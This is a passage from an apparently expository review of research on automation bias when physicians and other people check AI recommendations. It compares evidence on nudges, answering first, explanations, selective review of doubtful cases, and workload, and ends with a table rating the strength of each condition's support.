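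*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 follow-up by Qazi's group, tested a way to help physicians recognise wrong advice. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on benchmark tests, along with a score and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. Each recommendation's score was the average of ratings by three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

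This is one of the more promising results in medicine, but it is unclear how much of it comes from better checking. The light reminded physicians to be careful, but it also gave them new evidence in the form of three more AI models' opinions. The researchers planted the errors, and other models may spot a planted error more easily than one ChatGPT makes itself. Language models can miss the same errors, and then a wrong recommendation would get a green light and be more convincing than before. The reported gain also combines right and wrong recommendations, so it doesn't separate the correction rate from the false-correction rate. Since half of the recommendations were wrong, general suspicion helped more in this trial than it would with a good tool in a clinic.

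### Answering before seeing the advice

A physician who writes down her own diagnosis first can compare it with the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of this so far in diagnosis. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 3 percentage points higher than those who answered first, but this could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was large enough to detect only differences of about 10 points or more.

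On the most practical parts of the cases, the final diagnosis and the next steps, the 27 physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) than the 43 who answered first. They also took about a minute less per case, 631 seconds compared with 688. The difference in time was not significant until Everett and colleagues left out six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions.

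Requiring physicians to answer before seeing the AI's opinion brought no detectable benefit, and it may have taken some extra time and somewhat reduced accuracy. The scores don't show which of the AI's suggestions were right, so we can't calculate correction or false-correction rates from them. Among the 146 cases in which physicians answered first, seeing the AI's opinion raised the score for the practical parts in 52 and lowered it in 12.

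The first answer probably didn't help more for two reasons. First, a physician who has committed to a diagnosis may defend it, as doctors in the kidney trial often did, which could raise the false-correction rate as well as the correction rate. Second, if the AI is right 90% of the time, each extra percentage point of false corrections lowers accuracy as much as nine extra points of corrections raise it.

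The other reason is that the physician's answer influenced the AI's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of hers in 48% of the cases where it had seen them and 3% of those where it hadn't. Software could avoid this problem by producing the AI's answer before receiving hers, and a trial of that design would be a fairer test of having the physician answer first.

Outside medicine, the results are better but still mixed. Designers call such requirements cognitive forcing functions, features that interrupt a person before she can accept an answer automatically. In one-off decisions, they reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, according to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026). But three versions failed to reduce it among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly those who don't much enjoy hard thinking. *An Experimental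 Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that people often find the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome. A busy clinic might therefore switch them off.

One way to limit the frustration is to interrupt people only when they seem too trusting. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a ten-second pause between the AI's recommendation and the final decision, used only when a person's trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10. The pause reduced over-reliance and improved final accuracy, perhaps because it gave people time to notice wrong answers. When trust was below 5, a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not stop people from relying on it too little, perhaps because it gave them no new reason to accept a right answer.

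### Explanations

The pooled experiments couldn't show whether explanations help people catch an AI's errors or only make its answers more persuasive. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They had 101 US radiologists each diagnose the same 20 cases from a short description and scans. They randomly assigned each radiologist to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

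Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the plain diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). Those who saw the list of five were right only 2.5 points more often than those without AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians recognise the AI's errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list:

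| Type of output | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges cover cases where the explanation was right and where it was wrong. When the AI gave step-by-step reasoning, radiologists rejected about 70% of its wrong diagnoses. They rejected about the same share or slightly more when it gave only the diagnosis. The reasoning mainly made them more willing to accept right diagnoses, so it seems to have lowered the false-correction rate without raising the correction rate, which is still useful when the AI is usually right.

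Part of the gain also came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a plain diagnosis. In cases where all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong, the format made no significant difference, but an analysis that adjusted for the AI's accuracy still favoured step-by-step reasoning. The figures for wrong diagnoses come from only four to seven cases per format, so one misleading case could change them considerably. GPT-4 alone did better than any group of radiologists, so there was no synergy.

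The list of five diagnoses seems to have been harmful when the top one was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so physicians stop thinking of diagnoses that aren't on it. This resembles an omission error.

Whether an explanation makes checking easier may matter more than its length. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task unaided. Consistent with this, Manzey's students completed 97.6% of the necessary checks when a diagnosis needed only two readings, but 91.1% when they also had to adjust the system and watch what happened. A maths tutor can easily check a worked solution that shows every line, but a radiologist given a paragraph explaining why a shadow is a tumour may still have to read the whole scan herself.

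### Sending people only the doubtful cases

A reviewer who checks every output may spoil many that were right, so it may be better to show her only the outputs most likely to be wrong. In the earlier invented example, an AI got 900 of 1,000 tasks right, and a reviewer fixed 30% of its errors but spoiled 5% of its right answers, for a net loss of 15 right answers. Suppose the AI can mark 200 outputs as doubtful, and these contain 80 of its 100 errors. If the reviewer checks only those, she fixes 24 errors and spoils 6 of the 120 right answers, for a net gain of 18, while checking a fifth as many outputs.

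Over all 1,000 tasks, selective review lowers the correction rate from 30% to 24%, but it lowers the false-correction rate proportionally much more, from 5% to about 0.7%. It also lets 20 errors reach people unchecked. If the errors the AI makes with high confidence are also the most dangerous, selective review could do more harm than good. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer is as good at doubtful cases as at the rest, but cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for her too.

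Some evidence suggests that dividing the work this way can help. It produced synergy in Hemmer and colleagues' image task, and in the MASAI trial a second radiologist read mainly the riskiest tenth of mammograms. But neither result shows how well the same people would have done if they had reviewed every AI output, so neither shows how much selecting cases helped.

Selective review would also reduce workload, so reviewers might check each item more carefully. Manzey's students checked less when each check was harder. This is indirect evidence that effort matters, but the students did not have more checks to do. None of the experiments described here randomly gave some reviewers longer queues than others. A hospital could test the effect of queue length by randomly assigning reviewers queues of 20 or 60 drafts, planting known errors in them, and comparing the correction and false-correction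 rates.

### Conditions and the evidence for them

| Condition | Best evidence | Strength of support |
|---|---|---|
| The checker has seen the tool fail | Manzey and colleagues: 4.5% followed a wrong diagnosis, against 20.4% of others | Moderate; randomised, but one simulation and only 11 errors |
| The checker has learned about both kinds of error | Skitka: 2.59 wrong instructions followed, against 3.84 | Some for wrong instructions; none for missed events |
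| Checking is easier than doing the task | Five studies summarised in *AI Watchdog* | Moderate; mostly tested through explanations |
| Other AI models flag doubtful answers | *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*: 7.6 points higher | Promising; one trial with planted errors |
| The AI shows its reasoning step by step | Spitzer and colleagues: 7.2 points above a plain diagnosis | Some for accepting right answers; little for catching wrong ones |
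| The checker pauses when her trust is high | *Adjust for Trust*: less over-reliance and better accuracy | Some; not tested in clinics or classrooms |
| The checker answers before seeing the AI's answer | Everett and colleagues: 82%, against 85% when the AI went first | Mixed; better results in some non-medical tasks |
| People review only doubtful cases | Hemmer and colleagues' image task | Plausible; no direct comparison with full review |
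| The checker has a manageable workload | Manzey and colleagues: fewer complete checks when checking was harder | Indirect only |
| A second person, a prompt or an order to verify | Skitka: no significant effect | Little; small benefits remain possible |
| Someone holds the checker accountable | Experiment with professional pilots: no significant effect | Little; feeling accountable went with more checking |
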